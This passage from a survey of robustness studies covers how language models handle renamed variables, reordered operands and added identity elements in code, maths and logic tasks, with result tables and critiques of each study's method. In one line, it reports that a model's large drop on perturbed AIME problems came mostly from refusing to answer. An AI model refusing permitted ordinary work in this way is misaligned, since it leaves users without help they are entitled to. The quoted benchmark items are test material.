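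Renaming more variables changed more predictions by the two networks that rely on tree paths, code2vec and code2seq, but had little effect on GGNN. The researchers took methods with at least four variables from the large collection and renamed a quarter, half or three quarters of the variables. Going from a quarter to three quarters raised the share of changed predictions from 45.6% to 57.0% for code2vec and from 43.2% to 58.8% for code2seq, but only from 33.4% to 34.6% for GGNN. Renaming every variable at once produced the same pattern. GGNN is probably less affected because its extra connections still link the uses of a variable after its name has changed.

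### Swapping Python's built-in names

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used a harsher test. Python lets a program reassign even its built-in functions, so a prompt can begin like this:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` measures length and `len` prints. The correct body is therefore `len(print(x))`, but language models preferred the usual `print(len(x))`.

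When two names are swapped, both remain in use but their meanings are exchanged, so the correct answer changes. After an ordinary renaming, the answer stays the same apart from the new name. A model that ignores names can therefore pass an ordinary renaming test, but it will fail the swap test.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from GitHub and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the correct and incorrect bodies. Every model preferred the incorrect body every time, so accuracy was zero. The title's claim that larger models fail harder refers to how strongly they preferred the incorrect body. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, this preference grew with size, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 between the logarithms of model size and error. Each family had only a few sizes, and CodeGen, a family trained on code, showed little or no trend.

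Chat models, which had to choose between the two programs, also did far worse than chance. Anthropic's models chose correctly 10–18% of the time, with the larger one doing better, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. All these models are at least three years old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

### Repairing programs

A natural new name is a gentler change. Rabbi and Yang (2026), in *HEJ-Robust*, applied it to small Java programs with deliberately inserted bugs. They renamed one local variable, method or parameter per program, using a language model to suggest names that a developer might choose, such as `count` for `temp`. Five small repair models then proposed ten patches for each bug, and a bug counted as fixed if any patch passed all the tests. These are the numbers of bugs fixed before and after renaming:

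| Model | Local variable (100 bugs) | Method (149 bugs) | Parameter (about 160 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLBART base | 17 → 7 | 36 → 33 | 35 → 37 |
| PLBART large | 28 → 11 | 47 → 44 | 47 → 49 |
| CodeT5 small | 24 → 9 | 40 → 36 | 41 → 38 |
| CodeT5 base | 33 → 14 | 52 → 48 | 53 → 52 |
| CodeT5 large | 31 → 13 | 49 → 47 | 52 → 50 |

These counts are worked back from the paper's percentages, which match the number of bugs fixed divided by the number of bugs plus the number fixed. For example, one of the paper's other tests has seven bugs and a score of 12.5%. One fix gives that score under this formula, 1/(7 + 1), but no number of fixes divided by seven does. The published losses of 50–57% for local variables are therefore slightly too low, and the models actually lost 58–63% of their fixes.

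Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models rely on naming patterns learned in training. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why renaming a parameter had almost no effect when the new names were chosen by the same method. They also removed every case in which the mutation altered the buggy line, so the models saw the line they had to repair unchanged. A fault in the local-variable test, such as correct patches that no longer compile with the renamed program, would produce the same results. Running a known correct patch on every mutant would show whether the test had such a fault.

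The larger models were no more robust to renaming than the smaller ones. CodeBLEU, a measure of how similar two pieces of code look, barely changed. For PLBART base, the score fell from 82.1 to 81.9, while the number of repaired programs fell from 17 to 7.

### Meaningless and misleading names in code

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared meaningless and misleading names on 20 short Python and JavaScript functions, renaming functions as well as variables. The models had to predict each function's output for a given input:

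| Model | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.4% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

The two models that could do the task reasonably well lost almost no accuracy with meaningless names, but 11 or 12 percentage points with misleading ones. In an earlier study, the accuracy of fifty computer science students on the same task fell only slightly, from 40.5% with the original names to 38.7% with meaningless names and 38.0% with misleading ones. Each model's figure combines 25 runs with different prompts, but there are only 20 functions, so a few unusual functions could account for several points.

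Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, found a similar order on other tasks, which were matching code to descriptions, searching for code, summarizing it and completing it. They replaced names with similar words, with placeholders such as `var0`, or with names copied from an unrelated program. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, generally performed worse as the names became less informative and then misleading. Their answers often drifted toward the meaning that the copied names suggested.

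Models have good reason to use names in some of these tasks. A programmer summarizing an unfamiliar function would use them too, so a poorer summary of a badly named function doesn't necessarily show a defect in the model. A summary that contradicts what the code does is stronger evidence of one. Shen and colleagues also asked models to infer a variable's type when the nearby code gave the answer, and names mattered less there.

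A model that answers wrongly after variables are renamed may still represent what those variables do. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify a variable's role, such as stepping through a loop. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a variable with the role above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Changing to neutral names lowered the score by only 0.006–0.017, to about 0.88, while the score of a classifier that used only the name fell from 0.60 to 0.49.

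### Putnam problems with four kinds of names

The most detailed results in mathematics come from Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their method, GAP, automatically makes several versions of a problem. They applied it to 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, and named the resulting collection PutnamGAP. Of the original problems, 803 ask for a proof and 248 for a calculation.

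Each problem has four renamed versions. One problem asks for the shape of a buoy with the greatest volume, and its solution uses the radius r, the height h and the volume V. These are the replacements:

| Style | r | h | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | `radius` | `altitude` | `volume` |
| Unrelated | `monument` | `daybreak` | `calendar` |
| Misleading | `perimeterlength` | `depthvalue` | `surfacearea` |
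| Garbled | `qzxwvtnp` | `yrklsfhd` | `mnbvcxza` |

OpenAI's o3 generated the new names, and a program rejected any that clashed with another name in the problem. Constants such as π kept their names.

A fifth version, the rewrite, changes the problem and its answer, so it isn't a mutant in the sense used for renaming. The original buoy has two cones, each as tall as the cylinder between them, and the best ratio of height to radius is about 0.89. The rewritten buoy has a single cone half as tall as the cylinder, with a different rule for which surfaces count, and the best ratio is about 1.55. Both problems can be solved by the same plan, which is to write down the area and the volume, eliminate one variable, differentiate, check the endpoints and work out the ratio.

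Eighteen models attempted every version once, and a language model graded the solutions against a reference. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original problems and the change in percentage points for each version:

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | −3.1 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
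| Grok 4 | 60.1% | −1.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 | −4.9 | −14.6 |
| o3 | 51.5% | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | −0.2 | −3.8 | −1.9 | −5.2 | −15.2 |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | +1.5 | −3.2 | −3.0 | −1.1 | −12.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.6% | −1.7 | −1.5 | −4.6 | −3.4 | −9.4 |
| Qwen3 | 28.2% | +1.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −13.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.2% | −1.4 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −3.8 | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | −3.5 | −4.3 | −4.8 | −5.1 | −12.7 |
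| GPT-4.1 | 24.9% | −1.5 | −3.7 | −2.9 | −2.3 | −10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | −2.5 | −3.2 | −4.4 | −4.9 | −11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.8% | −0.9 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama 4 | 15.7% | −1.2 | −2.7 | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover | 15.5% | −0.3 | −1.5 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −6.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8.8% | +0.1 | −2.4 | −1.5 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −3.4 |
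| Mistral | 5.5% | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.3% | −0.8 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −2.6 |
| **Average** | 28.3% | −0.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −10.0 |

Descriptive names made little difference. The other three naming styles lowered scores by about three points on average, and misleading and garbled names each lowered every model's score. The effect is small but too consistent to be sampling error.

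When variables had misleading names, 63% of Claude Opus 4's lost answers were responses that had shrunk to under 200 characters or to less than a quarter of their original length. With descriptive or unrelated names, the figure was 1–2%. Hao and colleagues treat such responses as a separate kind of failure, in which the model seems to abandon the problem rather than attempt the mathematics and get it wrong.

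A repeat of the test used 159 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems. Each of six models was tested with two of the renaming styles, and accuracy fell in all 12 cases. The largest drop was 21.4 points, for GPT-4.1 nano with garbled names.

### How many losses are due to the names

Invariance failure rates were much larger than the changes in accuracy. Across all 18 models, they were 30.0% for descriptive names, 33.6% for unrelated names, and 35.7% each for misleading and garbled names. Each model attempted each version only once, so these rates do not show that renaming destroys a third of a model's ability.

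The average model solved 28.3% of the original problems. With descriptive names, it failed 30.0% of the problems it had solved, a loss of about 8.5 percentage points. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, so it must have gained about 7.7 points by solving problems it had originally failed. Repeated attempts at unchanged problems would also produce nearly equal losses and gains. With garbled names, the average model lost about 10.1 points and gained about 6.9. The harm from garbled names is therefore closer to the net drop of about three points than to the ten points lost.

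The buoy problem shows that some of the losses can't come from renaming. Its question describes the buoy in words and contains no variables, so the text is identical in all four renamed versions. Only the reference solution contains the new names. If a model solves the original and fails a "renamed" version, either the model has given two different answers to the same question or the grader has judged similar answers differently. Including problems like this also dilutes the measured effect of renaming on the others. Scoring them separately would provide a control.

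Losses were far rarer where the model was usually right. On ALG514, a set of 514 algebra word problems, one model solved 93.6% of the originals. With garbled names, it failed 35 problems it had previously solved, an invariance failure of about 7%, and solved 13 it had previously failed.

The newest model in any of these renaming tests is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Hao and colleagues ran on a sample of 100 Putnam problems. After excluding failed requests, they had 85–87 pairs for each style:

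| Names | Original | Renamed | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 59.3% | 55.8% | −3.5 |
| Unrelated | 58.1% | 53.5% | −4.7 |
| Misleading | 58.6% | 50.6% | −8.1 |
| Garbled | 58.8% | 47.1% | −11.8 |

Only the drop for garbled names is statistically significant, and it is a net loss of ten problems. The sample is too small to show whether this model is more fragile than the earlier ones, but the results give no sign that the fragility has disappeared.

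### Rewrites that keep the plan

Scores fell about three times as many points with the rewrites as with garbled names. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main remaining weakness of language models in advanced mathematics is transferring a proof plan to a new setting, and that difficulty with new names is minor by comparison.

Part of the gap exists simply because many rewrites are harder problems. The researchers had another language model compare the difficulty of each pair without seeing any results. It rated 487 of the 1,051 rewrites harder than the original, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the most damaging renaming style. On 333 pairs of similar length, the drops were 5.6 and 3.1 points. In both comparisons, the rewrites still lowered accuracy more than renaming did, but by one to three points instead of seven.

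The paper also states that the gap doesn't close for stronger models. That is true in percentage points, but the five strongest models lost a smaller share of their original accuracy on the rewrites (about 26%) than the next nine did (about 48%).

### Supplying the start of a solution

To see whether the two kinds of failure differ, Hao and colleagues took problems that a model had solved in the original form but failed in another version, and asked again. They did this with four models, in three ways. The model received the problem alone, the problem with the opening of an expert's solution, or the problem with the opening of its own earlier correct solution, with the names replaced to match. Each opening stopped at the first equation, and a filter removed anything that gave away the conclusion. These are the shares of failures that became successes:

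| Version | Problem alone | Expert's opening | Model's own opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 26.7% | 44.1% | 31.4% |
| Unrelated names | 22.8% | 41.3% | 30.7% |
| Misleading names | 24.8% | 37.6% | 30.1% |
| Garbled names | 23.6% | 35.3% | 22.7% |
| Rewrite | 15.8% | 23.3% | not applicable |

About a quarter of the renaming failures disappeared when the model tried again, which confirms that many of them weren't stable. The expert's opening helped further. Across the four styles, the model succeeded in 90 cases with the opening but not with the problem alone, and in 28 cases with the problem alone but not with the opening. For the rewrites, the numbers were 15 and 6, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers therefore describe renaming failures as repairable and rewrite failures as resistant to the same help.

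The evidence for that contrast is weak. The ratios of rescues to reversals are not very different, at 3.2 for renaming and 2.5 for rewrites. The result for rewrites is not statistically significant largely because there were only about 120 cases, compared with more than 400 for renaming.

It is also unclear whether the expert's opening fixes a problem specific to names. The opening often contains a useful mathematical idea, such as the form of the answer, which would probably help with the original problem too. Giving the same opening to models that had failed the original would show how much it helps there. The model's own opening also used the new names, but it brought no clear improvement, with 63 rescues and 44 reversals.

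### Surface changes to AIME problems

Some newer models look much steadier in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* by Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026). They applied 13 changes to the text of problems from the AIME, an American competition for school students, and ran each problem 8 or 16 times. Averaged over the changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because it refused to answer. The worst open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, lost about 54%.

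None of the 13 changes is a plain renaming. The closest is "Wrappers", which replaces `p` with `3(p)` and includes an explanation that `3(p)` means `p`. Another, "Opposites", replaces words with their antonyms and supplies the definitions. Golikov and colleagues report that all the models did relatively well on changes of this kind. The large drops in performance came from reversing the letters of words or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. Some models used up their 32,000-token limit on such problems, which the researchers counted as a failure. The open-weight models' sharp drop in performance is therefore poor evidence about the effect of renaming.

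The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't contradict those from PutnamGAP. The AIME prompts explain how to undo the change, so a model can restore the original problem before solving it. The renamed Putnam problems include no such explanation. AIME answers are also whole numbers that a program can check exactly, while most Putnam problems require a proof, which needs a strict grader. A fair comparison would test the newer models on the renamed Putnam problems, with several attempts at each.

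### Patterns across the studies

In code, misleading names do more harm than meaningless ones, at least for models that can do the task. In the Putnam problems there is almost no difference, with average drops of 2.9 points for misleading names and 3.2 for garbled ones. The likely reason is that a mathematical problem usually defines each symbol, as in "let `surfacearea` be the volume", whereas in a program the name is often the only description of a variable's purpose. Garbled strings may also be hard to copy correctly through a long proof, although none of these studies tests that.

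Renaming sometimes appears to help. In the test by Le and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B went from 15.6% to 23.4% with meaningless names. They suggest that unfamiliar names make a model less likely to match superficial patterns. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite also improved in the hardware-assertion study. But the first result comes from 20 functions, and the second could be due to chance. On the much larger Putnam set, the biggest gain was 1.5 points, for o4-mini with descriptive names. Renaming could plausibly help with particular programs, but there is no good evidence that it raises a capable model's accuracy overall.

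Whether stronger models are steadier depends on the measure. These are the average results for garbled names on the Putnam problems, with the models grouped by their original accuracy:

| Models | Average drop, points | Drop as a share of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five strongest (over 40%) | 4.3 | 8% |
| Middle nine (15–29%) | 3.3 | 14% |
| Four weakest (under 10%) | 1.6 | 25% |

The strongest models lose the most points because they start with higher scores, but they keep a larger share of their original score. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's LiveCodeBench results, GPT-5.2 also lost a far smaller share of its correct answers under renaming than two small models did. However, GPT-5.2 did lose accuracy on renamed CRUXEval programs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost a fifth of its score with garbled names. The results for the repair models also show that size alone doesn't make a model robust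 to renaming. None of these renaming tests includes a leading model from the second half of 2026.

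## Results when operands are reordered or identity elements added

Reordering operands and adding identity elements both cause models to lose correct answers, but most studies pool these mutations with other rewrites instead of measuring each alone. The clearest separate figures come from a test of logical reasoning, in which adding "and true" or "or false" to a conclusion changed about a third of the answers, and reordering the premises changed about 15%. Part of the effect may come from how the testers built and worded the mutants.

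### Learning the two rules from sums

Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model can learn from examples alone that order doesn't matter in addition and that adding zero changes nothing. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from scratch on short sums. In the smallest version, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 5 + 3 = 1. In two larger versions, they run from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 12. The model had to answer without writing any steps.

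Each test sum was a mutant of a sum in the training data:

| Rule | Training sum | Test sum |
|---|---|---|
| Order doesn't matter | 6 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 6 = 3 |
| Zero changes nothing | 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 3 |

A model could also pass this test by adding the numbers. Chang and colleagues therefore included an invented operation that gives each collection of numbers a random answer. Reordering the numbers or inserting a zero doesn't change the answer, but no calculation can produce it. To keep the model from ignoring order in every operation, they also trained it on three operations for which order matters, including one that always returns the first number.

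The model learned to handle an added zero much more easily than reordering. With about 1,000 training examples of each kind, it got nearly all the sums with an added zero right. It needed between 10,000 and 20,000 examples to pass 99% accuracy on reordered sums. In the smallest version, with 3,000 examples, it memorized every training sum but still didn't reach high accuracy on new orderings.

The design of the test probably explains much of this difference. A zero can be inserted in only six places in a sum of five numbers, and the other numbers stay in the order that the model saw in training. Reordering allows many more changes, since six different numbers can be arranged in 720 orders.

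The model did no better on real addition than on the invented operation. This suggests that it learned which expressions are equivalent rather than how to add. It can't have memorized all the orderings in the largest version, because 20,000 examples cover less than 1% of that version's almost 3 million sums of six nonzero numbers.

Chang and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can have settings that make it ignore order for addition but not for other operations. They construct these settings by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training finds them. The experiment shows that a small network can learn both rules, but finding out how a model trained on ordinary text treats 17 + 25 and 25 + 17 would require testing that model on such pairs.

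### Java code with added neutral elements

Lampion is a tool for testing models of Java code, built by Leonhard Applis, Annibale Panichella and Arie van Deursen. They first used it on CodeBERT. Applis, Panichella and Marang (2023), in *Searching for Quality*, then combined it with a search for the most damaging changes to the input of code2vec, the network that predicts method names. They used seven of Lampion's changes:

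| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Add a condition that always holds | `n = a;` → `if (true) { n = a; }` |
| Add a condition that never holds | `n = a;` → `if (false) { } else { n = a; }` |
| Add an unused variable | insert `int k = 5;` |
| Rename a variable | `increment` → `zoomedLucMusician` |
| Rename a parameter | `b` → `quickMinksTeacher` |
| Wrap a value in a function that returns it unchanged | `1` → a small function that returns 1 |
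| Add a neutral element | `x` → `x + 0`, or for text `s` → `s + ""` |

The new names come from Marang (2022), *Guided Metamorphic Transformations for Testing the Robustness of Trained Code2Vec Models*, the master's thesis on which the search is based. The neutral element for joining text is the empty string, `""`. This mutation also needs a condition, because a Java text variable can hold `null`, meaning no text, and `null + ""` gives the four-letter text "null". The list contains no operand swaps.

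The search starts with ten random lists of changes, applies each list to a sample of 350 items from a standard Java test set, and keeps the lists that lower code2vec's score the most. It then combines the surviving lists, adds or removes some changes, and repeats. A list can grow to about 20 changes. For comparison, the researchers also added changes at random.

Their main score, F1, measures how many words the predicted name shares with the real one. If the real name is `getMaxValue` and the model predicts `getValue`, both predicted words are right and two of the three real words are there, which gives an F1 of 0.8. They also recorded the mean reciprocal rank. This gives a prediction 1 if the real name is the model's top suggestion, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. These are the results after 15 rounds of a search for the lowest F1:

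| Measure | Start | Random changes | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The genetic search lowered F1 by ten points, while random changes lowered it by three. Marang reports an average decrease of about 19%. If that figure is relative, it is close to the ten-point drop, since a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 is a 20% decrease.

It is unclear whether code2vec got worse, though, because its mean reciprocal rank improved as its F1 fell, meaning that the real name moved up the list of suggestions. Applis and colleagues attribute this to shorter predictions, which are more often exactly right but get less partial credit when they are wrong.

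The published results don't give a separate figure for identity elements. The changes that appeared most often in the best lists were the always-true condition and the wrapper function, which add six and five nodes to the syntax tree, respectively. Renaming a variable adds none and appeared least often. This makes sense for code2vec, which represents a method as paths through its syntax tree. Adding a zero inserts only a plus sign and a constant, so its effect may fall between that of renaming and those of the two larger changes.

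Evidence on operand swaps in code is just as limited. ReCode combines results for these swaps with results for renaming and four other changes. Aditi's hardware study tested reordering separately, and the two models lost 10% and 16% of their correct behaviors.

### Twenty ways to restate a logic problem

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both mutations separately on logical reasoning problems. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion in English. The model must answer "true" if the premises imply the conclusion, "false" if they imply its opposite, and "unknown" otherwise. For example, if all social media applications have chat or video features, and TikTok is a social media application, it is true that TikTok has chat or video features.

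The problems come from three public collections, FOLIO, LogicNLI and ProverQA, which also state each problem in logical symbols. A program rewrites the symbols using a law of logic, and a language model translates the result back into English. This avoids a common fault of rewriting English directly, which is that a small change in wording can change what a premise implies. For example, if "car" is replaced with "vehicle", the premise "my vehicle has four wheels" no longer implies that I own a car.

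The 20 relations fall into four levels, according to whether they change a formula, the names, the set of premises or the conclusion. They produced 76,298 possible pairs of source case and mutant, and the researchers drew up to 200 per relation, or 3,091 in all. The last column gives the average violation rate for six models prompted to reason step by step. The pair counts below 200 are calculated from the published percentages.

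| Level | Change | Kind | Pairs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Formula** (24.8%) | "if A then B" → "not A, or B" | | 200 | 26.5% |
| | "not (A and B)" → "not A, or not B" | | 200 | 32.3% |
| | move "for every" or "for some" to the front | | 42 | 33.3% |
| | regroup and reorder parts joined by "and" or "or" | partly reordering | 200 | 18.9% |
| | rename a variable such as x | renaming | 22 | 35.6% |
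| | "for every x and y" → "for every y and x" | reordering | 200 | 15.6% |
| | "A or A" → "A" | | 12 | 16.7% |
| | "A or not A" → "true" | | 15 | 6.7% |
| | "A and true" → "A" | identity | 0 | – |
| | "A and (B or C)" → "(A and B) or (A and C)" | | 200 | 29.7% |
| **Names** (33.1%) | rename a person or thing | renaming | 200 | 32.1% |
| | rename a property or relation | renaming | 200 | 34.0% |
| **Premises** (16.3%) | reorder the premises | reordering | 200 | 14.8% |
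| | repeat a premise | | 200 | 15.9% |
| | add an irrelevant premise | | 200 | 14.8% |
| | add a premise that joins two others | | 200 | 22.2% |
| | split a premise in two | | 200 | 13.9% |
| **Conclusion** (33.8%) | "A" → "A and true" | identity | 200 | 30.4% |
| | "A" → "A or false" | identity | 200 | 37.5% |
| | "A" → "not not A" | | 200 | 33.4% |

Removing an identity element had no suitable cases, presumably because nobody writes "and true" in a premise.

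Across all relations, violation rates were 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 22.1% for o4-mini, 24.7% for DeepSeek Chat, 25.4% for Llama 3.3, 26.8% for GPT-5.2 and 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner. The collections include reference answers, so invariance failure can also be calculated. It ranged from 17% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 22% for GPT-5.2.

Random variation can't account for all of this, because it should produce about as many gains as losses. GPT-5.2 went from right to wrong on 16.5% of the pairs. In another 10.3%, its source answer was wrong and its mutant answer was different. Even if all of those mutant answers were correct, its accuracy would have fallen by about six points. The same calculation gives a fall of at least four points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and o4-mini, but only 0.6 points for Llama 3.3.

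### Reordering compared with identity elements

The two pure reorderings have violation rates of about 15%. For premise reordering, the rate ranges from 8.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 21% for DeepSeek Reasoner.

Repeating a premise, splitting one or adding an irrelevant one gives almost the same average, between 14% and 16%. Such different changes are unlikely to be equally confusing, so a more likely explanation is that these problems have a background level of instability that almost any change brings out. The same instability might appear if a tester ran an unchanged problem twice. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could but report no control runs on unchanged problems. The effect of order itself could therefore be much smaller than 15%.

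Identity elements have about twice the violation rate of reordering, which seems to contradict the GPT-2 experiment, where zero was the easier rule. However, the identity element in that experiment was always the same symbol, while in LGMT it is a whole sentence that the model has to read and judge. For example, LGMT adds "or five times five equals one" to "TikTok has chat features or video features". Double negation, which adds no such sentence, has a similar violation rate of 33.4%. The models may therefore be sensitive to any change in the conclusion, more than to identity elements in particular.

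The added sentence can also make the test invalid. Suppose the premises imply that TikTok has neither feature, so the original answer is "false". The premises don't mention arithmetic, so a model that reasons strictly from them can't rule out that five times five equals one and has reason to answer "unknown" for the mutant. The same can happen when the original answer is "true" and the mutant adds a true fact from outside the premises. The violation rates combine all three answers, so they don't show how often this occurred. A safer mutant would state the added fact as a premise in both versions.

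### The audit of false reports

Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of 360 of the 4,613 violations. GPT-5.4 first compared the English text of each mutant with its formula and flagged 54 cases as doubtful. The researchers then read those 54 and found four bad translations and one case where the grader had misread the model's answer, so they report a false-alarm rate of 1.38%.

The true error rate is probably higher. According to the paper, people read only the flagged cases, so any errors that GPT-5.4 missed among the other 306 remained in the results. The audit also compared each mutant with its formula rather than with the original English, so it couldn't catch a formula that was wrong from the start.

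The paper's main example of a renaming failure contains exactly this kind of error. The original problem concerns a text-summarization model. One premise is that it "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and the conclusion is that supervised learning is used to train it. The tested model correctly answered "true". In the mutant, made-up labels replace the properties and relations, and the premise becomes, in effect:

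> For every x, if the summarization model has relation Pre5 to x, then x has property Pre1.

This premise now states only what would follow if the summarization model had been trained with something. It doesn't imply that the model was, just as "every unicorn in the garden is white" doesn't imply that there is a unicorn in the garden. The other four premises are also conditional, and all five can be true together even if nothing has relation Pre5 to anything. But the mutant's conclusion is that some x with that relation exists, so the premises don't imply it and the correct answer is "unknown".

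The tested model answered "unknown" and gave this reason. The formula had lost part of the original premise before the renaming, but Zhou and colleagues count the answer as a failure and conclude that the model relies on the names. The data cleaning they describe removed unreadable formulas and contradictory premises, but neither step would find a formula that leaves out part of its premise.

One example doesn't show how common such errors are, but they would affect some relations more than others. Renaming a property changes every premise that mentions it, so the program has to translate those premises again from their formulas, while unchanged premises in the paper's examples keep their original English wording. This could explain part of the gap between renaming, at about 33%, and reordering the premises, at about 15%. A solver could settle the question by checking whether each original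 formula gives the reference answer.

### Four ways to prompt the models

To find out whether better instructions would help, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with four styles of prompt. The prompt asked for the answer directly or for step-by-step reasoning, and it either did or didn't include solved examples. These are the violation rates:

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Direct, with examples | Step by step, with examples |
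|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.1% | 26.8% | 23.7% | 18.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 20.5% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.3% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| o4-mini | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.4% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 20.7% | 29.4% | 26.1% | 20.5% |

When prompts included no examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning never lowered the violation rate, and it raised DeepSeek Reasoner's rate by almost nine percentage points. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives errors more chances to spread. But DeepSeek Reasoner also became more accurate. The share of pairs it got right both times rose from 49.9% to 56.7%, while the share where it gave the same wrong answer both times fell from 29.4% to 13.9%. Many of its consistent errors became inconsistent ones, which count as violations although they are no worse for the user.

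Prompting with both examples and step-by-step reasoning gave the highest accuracy for every model. For DeepSeek Reasoner, accuracy on the original problems rose to 81.8%, and invariance failure fell from 19% with direct answers to about 15%. No style of prompt brought any model's violation rate below 17%.

### Proving equivalent statements

Formal proof avoids the translation problem because both the statement and the proof are in a language that a computer can check. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that read a statement in Lean and write a complete proof, which Lean then accepts or rejects.

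These models produce a different proof on each attempt, so the researchers compare probabilities. Let s(T) be the probability that the model's proof of a statement T is correct. The model has success invariance if

s(T) = s(T′) for every pair of equivalent statements T and T′.

They call two statements equivalent if Lean's proof steps can turn each into the other, which is stricter than logical equivalence.

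Success invariance is a demanding standard. Lean stores n + 1 and 1 + n as different expressions, so a one-line proof that works for a statement about one may fail for the other. The proof then needs an extra step to swap the operands. A model can therefore succeed less often on a mutant because the proof is slightly longer, not because the model misread the statement.

Some older provers choose one proof step at a time, using only Lean's current proof state, which lists what remains to be proved. They treat two statements identically if Lean gives both the same initial proof state. This is true of statements that differ only in notation, but not of statements that differ in having n + 1 or 1 + n.

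### Building the rewritten problems

The researchers started from miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems in Lean. GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 rewrites of each and then renamed the variables in a fifth of them. After checks, the new collection, miniF2F-rw, contains 5,726 statements. In one of the problems, S is a set of whole numbers and the model has to prove that it has two members:

| | Condition for x to be in S | To prove |
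|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 < x and x² + 4x + 4 < 20 | size of S = 2 |
| Rewrite | 0 < x and (x + 2)² < 20 | 2 = size of S |

In both versions, S contains 1 and 2. The rewrite swaps the sides of an equation, which is a reordering, but it also factors an expression.

This mixture is typical of the collection. GPT-5.4 was told to swap operands and reverse equations, but also to write powers as products, divisions as multiplications and divisibility in terms of remainders. It was told not to add "and true". The results are therefore evidence about equivalent rewriting in general, but they don't isolate the effect of reordering or cover identity elements.

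Each rewrite comes with a Lean certificate showing that a proof of either version gives a proof of the other. To get from the rewrite to the original, the certificate derives the rewrite's conditions from the original's, and then the original's conclusion from the rewrite's. In the example, it has to show that x² + 4x + 4 < 20 means the same as (x + 2)² < 20, and that 2 = size of S gives size of S = 2. The researchers also removed needlessly strange rewrites, such as those that wrote 1 as the factorial of 0.

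When Lean's standard methods couldn't complete a certificate, Olejniczak and colleagues let DeepSeek-Prover-V2 try up to eight times. They repaired some of the remaining failures by hand and left out the rest. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was also one of the models they tested, so the collection may favor rewrites that it handles well, in which case its results understate the effect.

### Original and rewritten problems compared

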